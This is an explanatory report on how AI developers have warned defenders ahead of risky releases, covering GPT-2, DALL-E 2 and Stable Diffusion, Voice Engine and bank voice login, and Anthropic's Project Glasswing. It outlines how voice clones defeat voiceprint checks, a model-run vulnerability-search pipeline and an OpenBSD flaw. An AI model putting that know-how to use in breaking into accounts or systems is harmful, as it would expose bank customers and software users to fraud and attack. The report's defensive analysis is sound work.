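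Looking back, Clark found that all the misuses on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly years later, with far better models, and with less serious effects than OpenAI had feared. OpenAI had tested only some of its predictions. It had evidence about fake news articles, for example, but none about impersonating people online. Clark concluded that AI developers are fairly good at foreseeing what will become possible but poor at judging when that will happen or how much harm it will do.

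This is a problem for the argument that developers should warn on a forecast. It matters least when the advice is easy to follow, as it was in 2019, when the public only had to be a little more suspicious of what it read. But a forecast that uncertain would be a poor basis for telling thousands of banks to spend 18 months replacing a login system. The banks would need evidence that a model could defeat the system, such as a test against the product they use.

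### DALL-E 2 and the arrival of Stable Diffusion

OpenAI used a different kind of staged release for DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. It kept the model on its own computers and gradually let more people use it. A limited group of trusted users got access in April 2022. On May 18, *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that these users had made more than three million images and that OpenAI would start adding up to 1,000 people a week. A beta version followed in July.

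This arrangement let OpenAI see how people used the model and close the accounts of those who broke its rules. Its systems flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. Even if users had downloaded or shared all three million images, there would have been fewer than 1,500 flags and at most about 450 confirmed violations. The low rate was reassuring, but OpenAI had begun with people it trusted, and criminals might have used the model very differently.

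OpenAI asked its early users not to share realistic images that included faces. By July it had added safeguards, including one that rejected uploaded pictures with realistic faces, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI expands access to its DALL-E text-to-image model*. OpenAI also cautioned in its risk document that demonstrating the technology could lead others to invest more in it, according to a 2022 article preserved by the AI Incident Database.

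A competitor, Stability AI, caught up that summer. It had also planned a staged release, and its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* offered the image model to researchers first. Just over 1,000 researchers had the model by mid-August, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Unlike DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion had no filter to stop people from making pictures of public figures.

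Someone then leaked the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run it. The leak came 12 days after Stability AI first let people use the model on the company's servers, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Solaiman and colleagues had pointed out in 2019 that each additional partner makes a leak more likely.

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to everyone on August 22, 2022. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, Willison (2022) explained that the crucial difference from DALL-E 2 was that people could download the whole model and run it on a home computer with a good enough graphics card. Nobody could then monitor what they made or take the model away.

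OpenAI's restrictions had kept this kind of image generator out of general circulation for about four months after the preview began. They still applied to DALL-E 2 after August and may well have deterred casual misuse, but anyone OpenAI refused could now use Stable Diffusion instead. DALL-E 2's staged release would have made little difference to a defender who needed a year to prepare.

### Receipts and identity documents

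Fake pictures of public figures mainly deceive people. By March 2025, when OpenAI added a new image generator to GPT-4o, image models were good enough to forge receipts and identity documents, which companies often check with software. An employer may accept a photograph of a receipt as proof that an employee bought a meal, and a bank may open an account for someone who sends a photograph of a passport.

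Image models have continued to improve. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes edits that preserve more of the original picture's details. OpenAI kept the basic safeguards from the previous version, Images 2.0, and added others for the risks of more capable models.

Such safeguards can make it harder to forge a document with ChatGPT, but they don't protect a bank from forgeries made with other tools, and the bank usually can't tell which tool a customer used. After the release of Stable Diffusion, developers had strong reason to expect that people would eventually run comparable models without restrictions. The bank therefore needs to know when to stop trusting photographs, whatever safeguards any one developer adds.

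It is unclear whether OpenAI or any other developer gave banks or identity-check firms that warning before releasing these models. As with voice login, a short public notice with a date could have been enough.

Test results would have made such a notice more useful. A bank's software may reject a forged passport that looks perfect to a person and accept one that looks slightly wrong. Hong and colleagues measured how often cloned voices got past a speaker-verification model, and a developer could work with an identity-check firm to run the same kind of test on forged documents. Both would then know before the release whether the forgeries get through.

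Some alternatives to photographs take longer to introduce than others. Many companies already have records of card payments, which they can compare with employees' receipts. Many passports contain a chip with digitally signed data that an image generator can't forge, so a bank can ask customers to scan the chip with a phone. But some customers don't have a passport or a suitable phone, and the bank has to find another way to identify them. That could easily take longer than the four months between DALL-E 2's preview and the release of Stable Diffusion.

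### Were any defenders ready?

OpenAI spent the GPT-2 delay mostly on research and on watching for misuse. All four of its partners were research groups, and none ran a service that attackers were likely to flood with fake text. The company did discuss the model with activists and with "companies potentially targeted by disinformation campaigns", but its report doesn't name the companies or describe any changes they made. In May, OpenAI invited organizations that might be affected by language models to fill in an online form.

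Defenders still got something from the delay. Anyone who wanted to build a better detector could use OpenAI's sample texts and existing detectors, and the researchers' findings about readers and extremist groups were useful to the public. It's also hard to say who should have prepared for fake news, since no single organization is responsible for stopping it. But a few large email providers filter phishing messages for a great many people, and OpenAI could have given them the full model in February and asked what they needed before November.

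The DALL-E 2 preview mainly helped OpenAI improve its own filters and monitoring. Those improvements are worthwhile, but they don't help someone who receives a fake image made with another tool. Stability AI released its model to researchers first, but that stage lasted only weeks.

In all these cases the developer chose who got early access, mostly people who would study the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving that choice to a neutral "staged release board". The proposal was meant for outside auditors, who might otherwise keep quiet about a model's faults for fear of losing access. A board could also reserve places for email providers, banks and identity-check firms, and ask them how much time they need. Anthropic came closer to this in 2026, when it gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview.

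## OpenAI's Voice Engine and the advice to banks to drop voice login

On March 29, 2024, OpenAI published *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices*, a blog post about Voice Engine, a model that could copy a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The post encouraged four steps to prepare society for such models, and the first was to phase out voice authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information. This gave banks much more specific advice than OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 five years earlier, which didn't tell any particular company what to change. The other three steps were more general: explore policies to protect people's voices, educate the public about AI, and develop ways to trace where audio and video come from.

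OpenAI shared Voice Engine with about ten developers instead of releasing it. It had planned to let as many as 100 apply. The Japan Times reported that OpenAI cut the number after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers. The testers used the model to translate videos, give feedback to community health workers, and restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumor. They had to get each speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI set no date for a wider release. Jeff Harris, a member of its product staff, told TechCrunch that the company first wanted to understand where the technology was dangerous and have protections in place.

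### How voice login works and why cloning defeats it

A bank first needs a sample of the customer's voice. Halifax's *Voice ID* asks people to repeat "my voice is my password" several times over the phone. Chase's *Security as unique as your voice* describes a system that needs no set phrase because it analyzes the customer's voice during a conversation with an employee. Both systems turn the speech into a voiceprint, a set of numbers that describes the voice. Chase says its voiceprints cover more than 100 characteristics, including pitch, accent and the shape of the mouth and vocal tract.

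On the next call, the software makes a new voiceprint and accepts the caller if it is similar enough to the stored one. The bank or its supplier chooses the threshold. In 2017 a BBC reporter's twin brother got past HSBC's voice check by imitating the reporter, and HSBC responded by changing its security settings, according to IBTimes UK's *HSBC voice recognition security system duped by customer's twin brother*. Stricter settings can keep out a twin, whose voice still differs from the customer's. They work less well against a cloning model, because its developers train it to reproduce the traits that the software measures. As clones improve, their scores approach those of the real customer, until no threshold can accept the customer and reject the clone.

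OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (June 2024) explained how its model did this. Voice Engine had learned from recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would make when reading a given text. To copy someone new, it started with random noise and removed it step by step until the result matched how the person in the 15-second sample would say the words. It needed no extra training for each speaker, so an attacker with such a model could move quickly from one victim to the next, using a short clip of each.

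Some of the protections banks describe don't address voice cloning. Chase stores each voiceprint as a "mathematical equation" that works only with its own system, which helps if someone steals the bank's database. But a person cloning a voice needs only a recording of the customer, perhaps from a podcast or a video on social media. Asking for a random phrase would stop someone who had recorded the customer's spoken password, but a cloning model can speak any phrase the bank chooses.

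Clones don't pass every time. Joseph Cox, the journalist who got into a Lloyds account in 2023, failed several times before adjusting the synthetic voice to sound more natural, as Vice reported. If a clone has probability *q* of passing on each call and the calls are independent, the chance of getting in at least once in *n* calls is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The least successful program that Hong and colleagues tested had a pass rate of 43%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with three tries would get in about 81% of the time. In practice, a bad clone is likely to fail again, but an attacker can change the clone between calls, as Cox did. A bank can limit the number of attempts, but that also locks out customers calling from a noisy street.

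### A warning 13 months after the first public break-in

Banks had plenty of evidence about cloned voices before OpenAI's post. The Senate Banking Committee (2023) had collected several cases in a letter to TD Bank, and its members kept pressing the issue that summer.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Cox gets into a Lloyds account with a free clone from ElevenLabs |
| March 2023 | The Guardian reports that AI can fool the voice checks of Australia's tax office and its benefits agency, Centrelink |
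| April 2023 | A Wall Street Journal reporter fools her bank's credit card voice check with a clone |
| May 2023 | The committee's chairman, Sherrod Brown, writes to six large American banks |
| July 2023 | Brown and three other senators ask the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to act |
| March 2024 | OpenAI advises phasing out voice authentication |

Associated Press' *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024) noted on the day of OpenAI's announcement that several startups were already selling voice cloning, some of it to anyone who wanted it. Voice Engine needed a 15-second sample, but the NZ Herald had already described a Microsoft system, VALL-E, that needed only three seconds.

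OpenAI's advice was therefore late. Under the timing condition, the head start ended in February 2023 at the latest, when Cox showed that a free service could pass a bank's voice check. OpenAI had first developed Voice Engine in late 2022, so its head start was a few months at most, but it gave the advice about 15 months after that first version. It is unclear whether the first version could have passed a bank's check. Even if it could, and OpenAI had warned the banks immediately, a bank that needed 18 months to replace its voice login would have finished more than a year too late.

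To give banks enough time, OpenAI or another developer would have had to forecast in 2021 that convincing voice clones were coming. By March 2024, the most OpenAI could add was its authority, since a bank could dismiss a reporter's experiment as a stunt more easily than a leading AI company's advice to drop voice login altogether.

### Did OpenAI tell the banks directly?

OpenAI wrote in March that it was working with partners from "government, media, entertainment, education, civil society and beyond". In June it said it had been showing the technology to "global policymakers at the highest levels" since the summer of 2023. Financial regulators may have been among them, in which case some officials knew about Voice Engine more than six months before the public did.

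Neither post mentions any contact with banks. OpenAI had briefed reporters earlier in March, so some journalists probably heard before most of the companies that would have to act. A few days after the announcement, call center managers could read the advice in their trade press, for example in *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication* (Mitchell, 2024). OpenAI may have spoken privately with particular banks, but the public record suggests that banks learned of the advice from a general announcement, like everyone else.

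Brown's letters of May 2023, each sent to a bank's chief executive, were much more direct. In the one to TD Bank, he asked how often the bank reviewed its voice tools, what it was doing about AI in particular, and which outside companies supplied the software, and he requested answers within two weeks. According to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*, the other recipients were JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Charles Schwab. After comparing the replies, Brown and the other senators wrote to the CFPB that banks had no "uniform and robust approach" to such threats. The Senate Banking Committee published that letter in *Brown, Colleagues Urge CFPB to Protect Consumers from Scams Using AI*.

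The CFPB had already sent Vice a statement that February, after seeing a video of Cox's test. The agency promised to hold companies accountable for "shoddy practices" and said it expected them to follow the law whatever technology they used, but it did not tell banks to stop using voice login.

### Most of the banks kept it

Some people in the industry rejected OpenAI's advice. ValidSoft's *Security Implications of OpenAI’s Voice Engine* (2024) called abandoning voice authentication "misguided and incorrect" and argued that it meant retreating just as the threat was growing. ValidSoft sells voice authentication, so it had an interest in defending it. *Ban financial institutions from relying solely on voice authentication* (2024), a more moderate proposal from the think tank ITIF, would let banks keep voice checks as long as they also used another method.

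Eight months after OpenAI's post, the BBC journalist Shari Vahl tested the voice checks at two British banks, Santander and Halifax, using a clone of Vahl's voice that an expert had made from a radio interview. Vahl reported in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* that the clone passed at both banks, first through studio speakers and then through an iPad at a kitchen table. Vahl called from a registered phone number, so a thief would probably have needed to steal the phone as well.

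Both banks defended their systems. Santander said it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID. Halifax was confident that voice ID was more secure than "traditional knowledge-based authentication methods", meaning passwords and security questions, and pointed to its "layered approach". Lloyds, which is in the same banking group as Halifax, had given Vice almost the same answer 21 months earlier.

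OpenAI's advice did not end voice login, though some banks may have dropped it without announcing it. Many large institutions still offered it in 2026, including Lloyds and Halifax, whose systems journalists had publicly beaten, and Chase and Schwab, which had received Brown's letter. In Ireland, AIB's *What is Voice ID?* promised that customers would no longer need to answer security questions on every call. Fidelity told customers that a voiceprint "cannot be duplicated". HSBC's *Voice ID*, written for its offshore customers, warned that fraudsters might steal a security number "but they can't replicate your voice".

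Banks did add other checks. In 2025, American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* described banks combining voice with a PIN or a security question, and using software to detect synthetic speech. American Express' *Experience the Convenience and Security of Voice ID* says employees may still ask enrolled customers further questions. Chase offered an extra PIN step in its mobile app, and 75% of new users of face or fingerprint login turned it on, according to American Banker's *Chase adds login step to fight Face ID spoofing, AI deepfakes*, which suggests customers will put up with some inconvenience. These extra steps help only if the bank requires them before it reveals anything a criminal could use. Vahl's clone had got far enough to ask about an account, and criminals can use details of recent transactions to convince a customer that they work for the bank.

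The companies that supplied the software changed course more than the banks did. In May 2025, Amazon announced that it would end support for its voice login product. Google removed its voice login product from its website two months later. Microsoft had bought Nuance, whose product held 80–90% of the market in 2022 but had reportedly not been officially on sale since July 2024. In *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, Mitchell (2025) interviewed the consultant Matt Smallman, who thought better synthetic speech had made it easier for Amazon and Google to leave. The companies also had commercial reasons, since voice login was a marginal product for all three and large banks wanted more customization than Amazon and Google offered.

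Even then, many customers probably moved to another voice authentication service. Amazon recommended Pindrop, which specializes in voice authentication and deepfake detection, and let customers transfer their stored voice data to it, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, returned to the subject on July 22, 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference in Washington. He was terrified that "apparently there are still some financial institutions" that accept a voiceprint as proof of identity, according to the Associated Press' *Sam Altman says financial industry faces a massive ‘fraud crisis’* (2025). He called this "crazy" and said AI had "fully defeated" the method. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank supervisor, replied that new ways of verifying people might be something "we can think about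 partnering on".

"Fully defeated" is a little too strong, since individual clones often fail. But a login that lets in a determined attacker after a few calls provides little security, and this time OpenAI was speaking to people who could act on the warning.

### Were the banks wrong to keep it?

Banks had reason to like voice login. HSBC UK (2021) credited it with protecting almost £249 million of customers' money in a year and reported that attempted telephone fraud had fallen by half. The system had 2.8 million active users. These are HSBC's own figures, from before good voice clones were easy to make, and other changes may have contributed to the fall. Still, the older methods were weak, because criminals can buy stolen passwords and dates of birth or trick customers into revealing them. Mitchell argued that such tricks threaten security questions far more than voice checks.

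OpenAI's advice did not say what should replace voice login. A bank could have followed it by going back to asking for a mother's maiden name, which might have made its customers less safe. Banks usually defend voice login as better than security questions. That is reasonable, but security questions are the weakest alternative, and the comparison leaves out stronger ones such as a security key or a confirmation in an app.

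It is hard to tell how much money criminals have taken by cloning voices to get past these systems. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that synthetic voice attacks on financial institutions increased roughly 20-fold in 2024, and that about one in 750 banking calls raised suspicion of fraud. Attacks could still be rare if they started from a very low number, and a suspicious call may not involve fraud or a synthetic voice. In the journal's most striking case, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a call from a fake chief financial officer. The clone fooled a person, and no voice login was involved.

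The FBI's figures have the same limitation, because they cover every kind of AI scam and don't show how many involved a bank's voice check. According to the Dallas Fed, Americans filed 22,364 complaints about AI-related crime in 2025 and lost $893 million. That is about 2% of the cybercrime complaints the FBI received and 4% of the losses. The true total is likely higher, because many victims don't realize that a criminal used AI.

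The evidence therefore supports OpenAI's view that attackers can beat voice login, though it also gives some support to the banks' view that they don't often try. Lloyds told Vice in 2023 that other methods were more attractive to fraudsters. That may still be true, since it's often easier to persuade a customer to send money than to break into the account. Relying on that is risky, because criminals could quickly make attacks on voice login more profitable by automating the calls, and a bank that only then started replacing its login would need many months to finish.

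### What became of Voice Engine

BGR reported in 2025 that OpenAI had still not released Voice Engine, more than a year after the preview. The company used the underlying technology for preset voices, which it made from recordings of professional actors. When it introduced GPT-4o, a model that could speak directly, it limited the model's speech to preset voices too.

OpenAI then began to sell voice copying under another name. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access to Custom Voices", a service that lets businesses create a voice from a recording. By 2026, OpenAI was offering this only to approved customers and limiting each organization to 20 such voices. The speaker has to record a set sentence giving consent, and the system rejects a voice sample that doesn't match that recording. The sample can last up to 60 seconds. Any developer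 can create a voice from a written description, but OpenAI forbids asking for an imitation of a named person.

These rules make it harder to clone a stranger's voice with OpenAI's service. The consent check itself compares two voices, so someone with a good clone from another program might fake the consent recording. But an attacker who already has a good clone has little need for a second one.

In July 2026, OpenAI also gave free ChatGPT users its new GPT-Live voice models, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models*. The models make conversation more natural, which is a different ability from copying a particular customer's voice.

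About 21 months passed between OpenAI's advice and its announcement of broader access to Custom Voices. A bank that started an 18-month replacement on the day of the advice would have finished with nearly three months to spare. OpenAI's restraint therefore lasted long enough to be useful, but it didn't bind ElevenLabs or anyone else. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, raised this problem soon after the preview in *OpenAI is risk-testing Voice Engine, but the risks are clear*, which called for independent assessments that apply equally to careful companies and to those racing ahead.

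### Clear advice that nobody had to follow

OpenAI was right to name the defense that had failed and say what to do about it in one sentence that any bank manager could understand. It was also right to publish the advice, which gave small banks the same information as large ones. Doing so gave up very little secrecy, since the advice offered no technical help to criminals or rival developers.

The advice was one item in a long post that was mostly about a new product. It gave no date by which banks should stop using voice login and no results from tests on a bank's system. OpenAI repeated the same wording in June 2024, but there is little sign that it checked whether anyone was following the advice. Altman's use of "apparently" in 2025 suggests the company had not been keeping track.

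A named recipient and a deadline might not have been enough on their own. Senator Brown's letter had both and got answers, but Chase and Schwab were still offering voice login three years later. Brown had asked the banks to explain their systems, not to replace them, and the banks did not believe that voice clones were costing them much.

Better evidence might have changed the banks' minds. OpenAI had planned for up to 100 testers and used about ten, none of which it identified as a bank. It could have offered some of the unused places to banks and their software suppliers, under the same rules on consent, so that they could measure how often Voice Engine got past their own checks. Halifax could tell a journalist that it was confident in its layers of security, but it would have had a harder time saying so to its own engineers if they had found, for example, that half of the cloned calls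 got through.

Even with such results, each bank would have had a reason to wait, since its customers might resent a slower login if other banks kept the quick one. A financial regulator could have removed that reason by setting one deadline for all banks to drop voice login. The summer of 2023 would have been a good time for OpenAI to ask for a deadline, because it was already showing Voice Engine to senior policymakers.

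## Claude Mythos Preview and early access for defenders

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software, through a restricted access program called Project Glasswing. This let them repair their own code before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic went further than OpenAI, which had published advice for banks about voice cloning, by letting defenders use the capability it was warning them about.

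Early access gave defenders enough time to fix many individual flaws, because software flaws are usually quick to repair. But the model found flaws far faster than people could check and fix them, and other developers caught up sooner than Anthropic had expected.

### What Anthropic knew before the announcement

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of testing, so at some point in March Anthropic probably knew what the model could do. The improvement over earlier models was sudden. In one test, the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

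To search for new flaws, the researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate copies of the model then read the most promising files, guessed where flaws might be, ran the program to check, and wrote reports with attacks that demonstrated the problems. A final copy filtered out flaws that were real but too minor to matter.

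One search found a flaw that nobody had noticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps in the data that another computer has acknowledged receiving. An attacker could send a number so far out of range that the arithmetic wrapped around, like an odometer passing its highest reading, and two conditions that should never both be true were. The system then deleted the only entry in the list, tried to attach a new one to it, and crashed. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

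Anthropic hadn't trained the model specifically to attack software. Carlini and colleagues attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work. This makes such abilities harder to forecast from a developer's plans, because a model can gain them without its developer intending it.

Anthropic also had to convince people that the flaws existed without showing attackers where they were, because more than 99% were still unpatched when it made the announcement. For some findings, it published a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the full report. Nobody can work out the report from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. A match proves that Anthropic had written the report by the time it published the hash, but doesn't prove that the flaw is real.

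### Who heard first

Many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by April 7, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company also said it had been in "ongoing discussions" with US government officials about the model's uses in attack and defense, but it did not say which officials or when the talks began.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March | Anthropic tests the model on real software, and many partners get access |
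| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model, and US officials meet the heads of large banks |
| April 10 | The Bank of Canada meets Canadian banks and financial firms |
| April 30 | The UK's AI Security Institute publishes tests showing that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is nearly as capable |
| May 22 | Anthropic reports more than 10,000 serious flaws |
| June 2 | Anthropic adds about 150 organizations |
| Around the end of August | The Chinese company Z.ai lets anyone download GLM-5.3 |

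Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held the US meeting with the heads of several large banks on April 7, the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), published on Friday, April 10, reported that the group had met on Tuesday at the Treasury. CNBC's sources gave the same day, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Powell, Bessent convene banks over AI concerns*. Some reports were less precise, such as Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), which was dated April 13 and put the meeting in "this week".

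Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos Preview and similar future models, and were taking precautions. Bloomberg reported no deadline or request for a particular change. None of Anthropic's published examples concerned a bank's own systems. The closest was a browser attack that would let a criminal's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

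Other financial authorities acted within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on April 10, and the Telegraph reported that the Bank of England planned to ask bank and insurance executives how they were preparing. It is less clear whether these authorities had heard from Anthropic directly, since the announcement mentioned talks only with US officials.

Officials and the company also gave different accounts of how long the model would stay private. Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, said on April 10 that Anthropic had agreed to hold it back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic said it needed better safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Neither gave a date, so banks could not tell how much time they had before the release.

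### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic named 11 other launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them could search their own code and the open-source code they depend on.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens. Partners were to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

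Anthropic vetted its partners and used automatic classifiers to watch for misuse, according to hugobowne's *Section 3*, a summary of part of the model's safety documentation. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. They included power, water, healthcare and communications organizations, which the first group had largely lacked. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each new partner had to meet security requirements first, and that a successful attack on any of their codebases could be catastrophic. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

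In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of access that security teams can apply for, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them.

### What access gives that a written notice does not

Anthropic reported in a May 22 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Claude Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had helped it find two versions earlier. A notice that AI models were about to find many more browser flaws would not have brought Mozilla any closer to fixing them.

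Early access also lets defenders search code that the developer can't see. Much of the software that banks and cloud companies run is private, so only its owners can search it properly. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Because it ran the search itself, it didn't have to send its code to an outside researcher or have anyone send it a dangerous list of flaws.

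The same model can then help with repairs. Partners used it to write patches and check new code before release. Some also found other uses. One partner bank used it to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email.

Finally, access is more persuasive, because an engineer who has watched a model break the company's own product can make a strong case for money and staff. Within a month, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and all the partners together had found more than 10,000. The partners mostly rated the seriousness of the flaws themselves, and outsiders can't check flaws that are still secret. But Mozilla's 271 repairs alone show that the program was useful.

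Developers can't give everyone early access, because each new recipient adds to the risk of a leak. A public notice reaches a small water company as easily as Microsoft, so a developer that gives access to a few partners still owes everyone else a warning.

### Why people couldn't fix flaws as fast as the model found them

Partners repaired their own products, mostly in private. Meanwhile, Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers, and published a running count of the results.

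| Flaws in open-source software | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the model, mostly unchecked | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |

The May figures for reports and patches come from the copy preserved in a post on Openwall (2026), a security news site. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard, which also counts flaws found by other Claude models.

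In November, VulnCheck published a bleaker count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the public list of hashes and results. Poireault (2026) broke down the other entries in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws that were not marked as fixed and had yet to report 193. The remaining 2,073 entries were duplicates or findings Anthropic had withdrawn.

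The gap between 217 and 629 probably comes from how Anthropic publishes its data. The dashboard counts a patch once it lands, while the ledger names the project only when the disclosure period ends, often weeks later. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed a similar mismatch in September and suspected careless record-keeping. Either way, 217 is too low, because VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. The 217 figure also omits most of what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, as the German site KIberblick pointed out in *Glasswing* (2026).

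Even on the higher figure, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The first delay came before maintainers heard about a flaw, because outside security firms had to reproduce it, judge how serious it was and write a report. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the model's 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94% of those reviewed as real.

Maintainers were the second bottleneck. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from other people, and asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Companies did much better fixing their own code, which they could do with paid staff and without anyone else's agreement. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7.

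Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers patched another 532 flaws, or about 99 a month. By the end, 4,458 reported flaws were still without a known patch. At that pace,

4,458 ÷ 99 ≈ 45 months

Clearing the queue would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The true figure may be lower, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and many reports were recent. But the estimate shows why the average repair time is misleading. For one flaw, *m* in the timing condition is about two weeks plus the time users need to install the patch, but for the last flaw in a long queue it is years.

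Waiting also wastes work. By September, Garrity had found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

To move faster, Anthropic began sending more reports without human review. In October it launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and judge the results themselves. By November, 3,225 of its 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first. This shortened Anthropic's queue but left maintainers with more reports to check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports. According to VulnCheck, 19 of the 34 that he published were not vulnerabilities, six were minor, and nine still awaited a decision.

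Project Glasswing had put far more into finding flaws than into paying people to fix them. Alongside the $100 million in credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to organizations that support open-source software. Partners can also spend credits on writing patches, but credits don't give volunteer maintainers the time to decide whether a patch is safe. In June, the company said it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them. Anthropic has set shorter disclosure deadlines for 2027, which may push maintainers to act sooner but won't increase the hours they have for the work.

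### The organizations left outside

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. For the Treasury meeting, Bessent and Powell summoned only banks that regulators consider important to the whole financial system. The chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among those summoned. So smaller banks had to rely on the news and whatever their own regulators told them.

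If access has to be limited, it makes sense to start, as happened here, with the technology companies that can repair the most widely shared code. A small bank buys most of its software, so when Microsoft repairs Windows, the bank gets the benefit by installing an update. One engineer at Microsoft can therefore protect far more banks than an engineer working at a single bank.

This doesn't help with programs a bank wrote itself or products from a supplier outside the group. It also gives the bank more work. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Mythos Preview could turn a published patch into an attack on anyone who hadn't installed it. So organizations outside the program needed to know, at least, that many more updates were coming and that they would have less time than usual to install them.

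Anthropic did give some advice of this kind in May. It told organizations to test and install updates faster, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep detailed logs. It acknowledged that none of this was new. It also offered other customers' security teams, on request, the tools that partners had used. Both the advice and the tools were useful, but they came more than six weeks after the partners' head start became public, and a small company without a security team could do little with the tools.

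Foreign institutions' access to Mythos Preview depended partly on the US government's decisions. In late April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had cited national security in urging Anthropic not to widen access, as recounted in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI was helping US agencies and allied governments sign up for its own defender program. Anthropic expanded access in June after several weeks of work with the US government.

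That dependence continued after June. The US government later issued an export control directive suspending all access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A foreign water company that relies on such a model for its security work has to plan for losing it at short notice.

Even after the expansion, only about 200 organizations had access, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The contracts also limited what partners could tell others until Anthropic loosened them. A fairer program would have published its selection criteria in April, reserved places for suppliers shared by small banks and hospitals, and required partners from the start to pass on urgent findings.

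### Was the threat overstated?

Patrick Garrity, the researcher behind VulnCheck's counts, thought the evidence fell well short of Anthropic's claims and wondered whether the launch had been mostly marketing. Attackers were known to have used two of the 442 published flaws traced to the company. The 442 were only about 0.5% of all the flaws published in 2026 by early November.

The low rate of attacks is reassuring about those 442 flaws, but it is weak evidence about the wider danger. Most of the flaws became public only after someone had written a patch, when a flaw is least useful to an attacker. If criminals used a similar model to find a different flaw, nobody would credit it to Anthropic. A successful warning would also produce a low rate.

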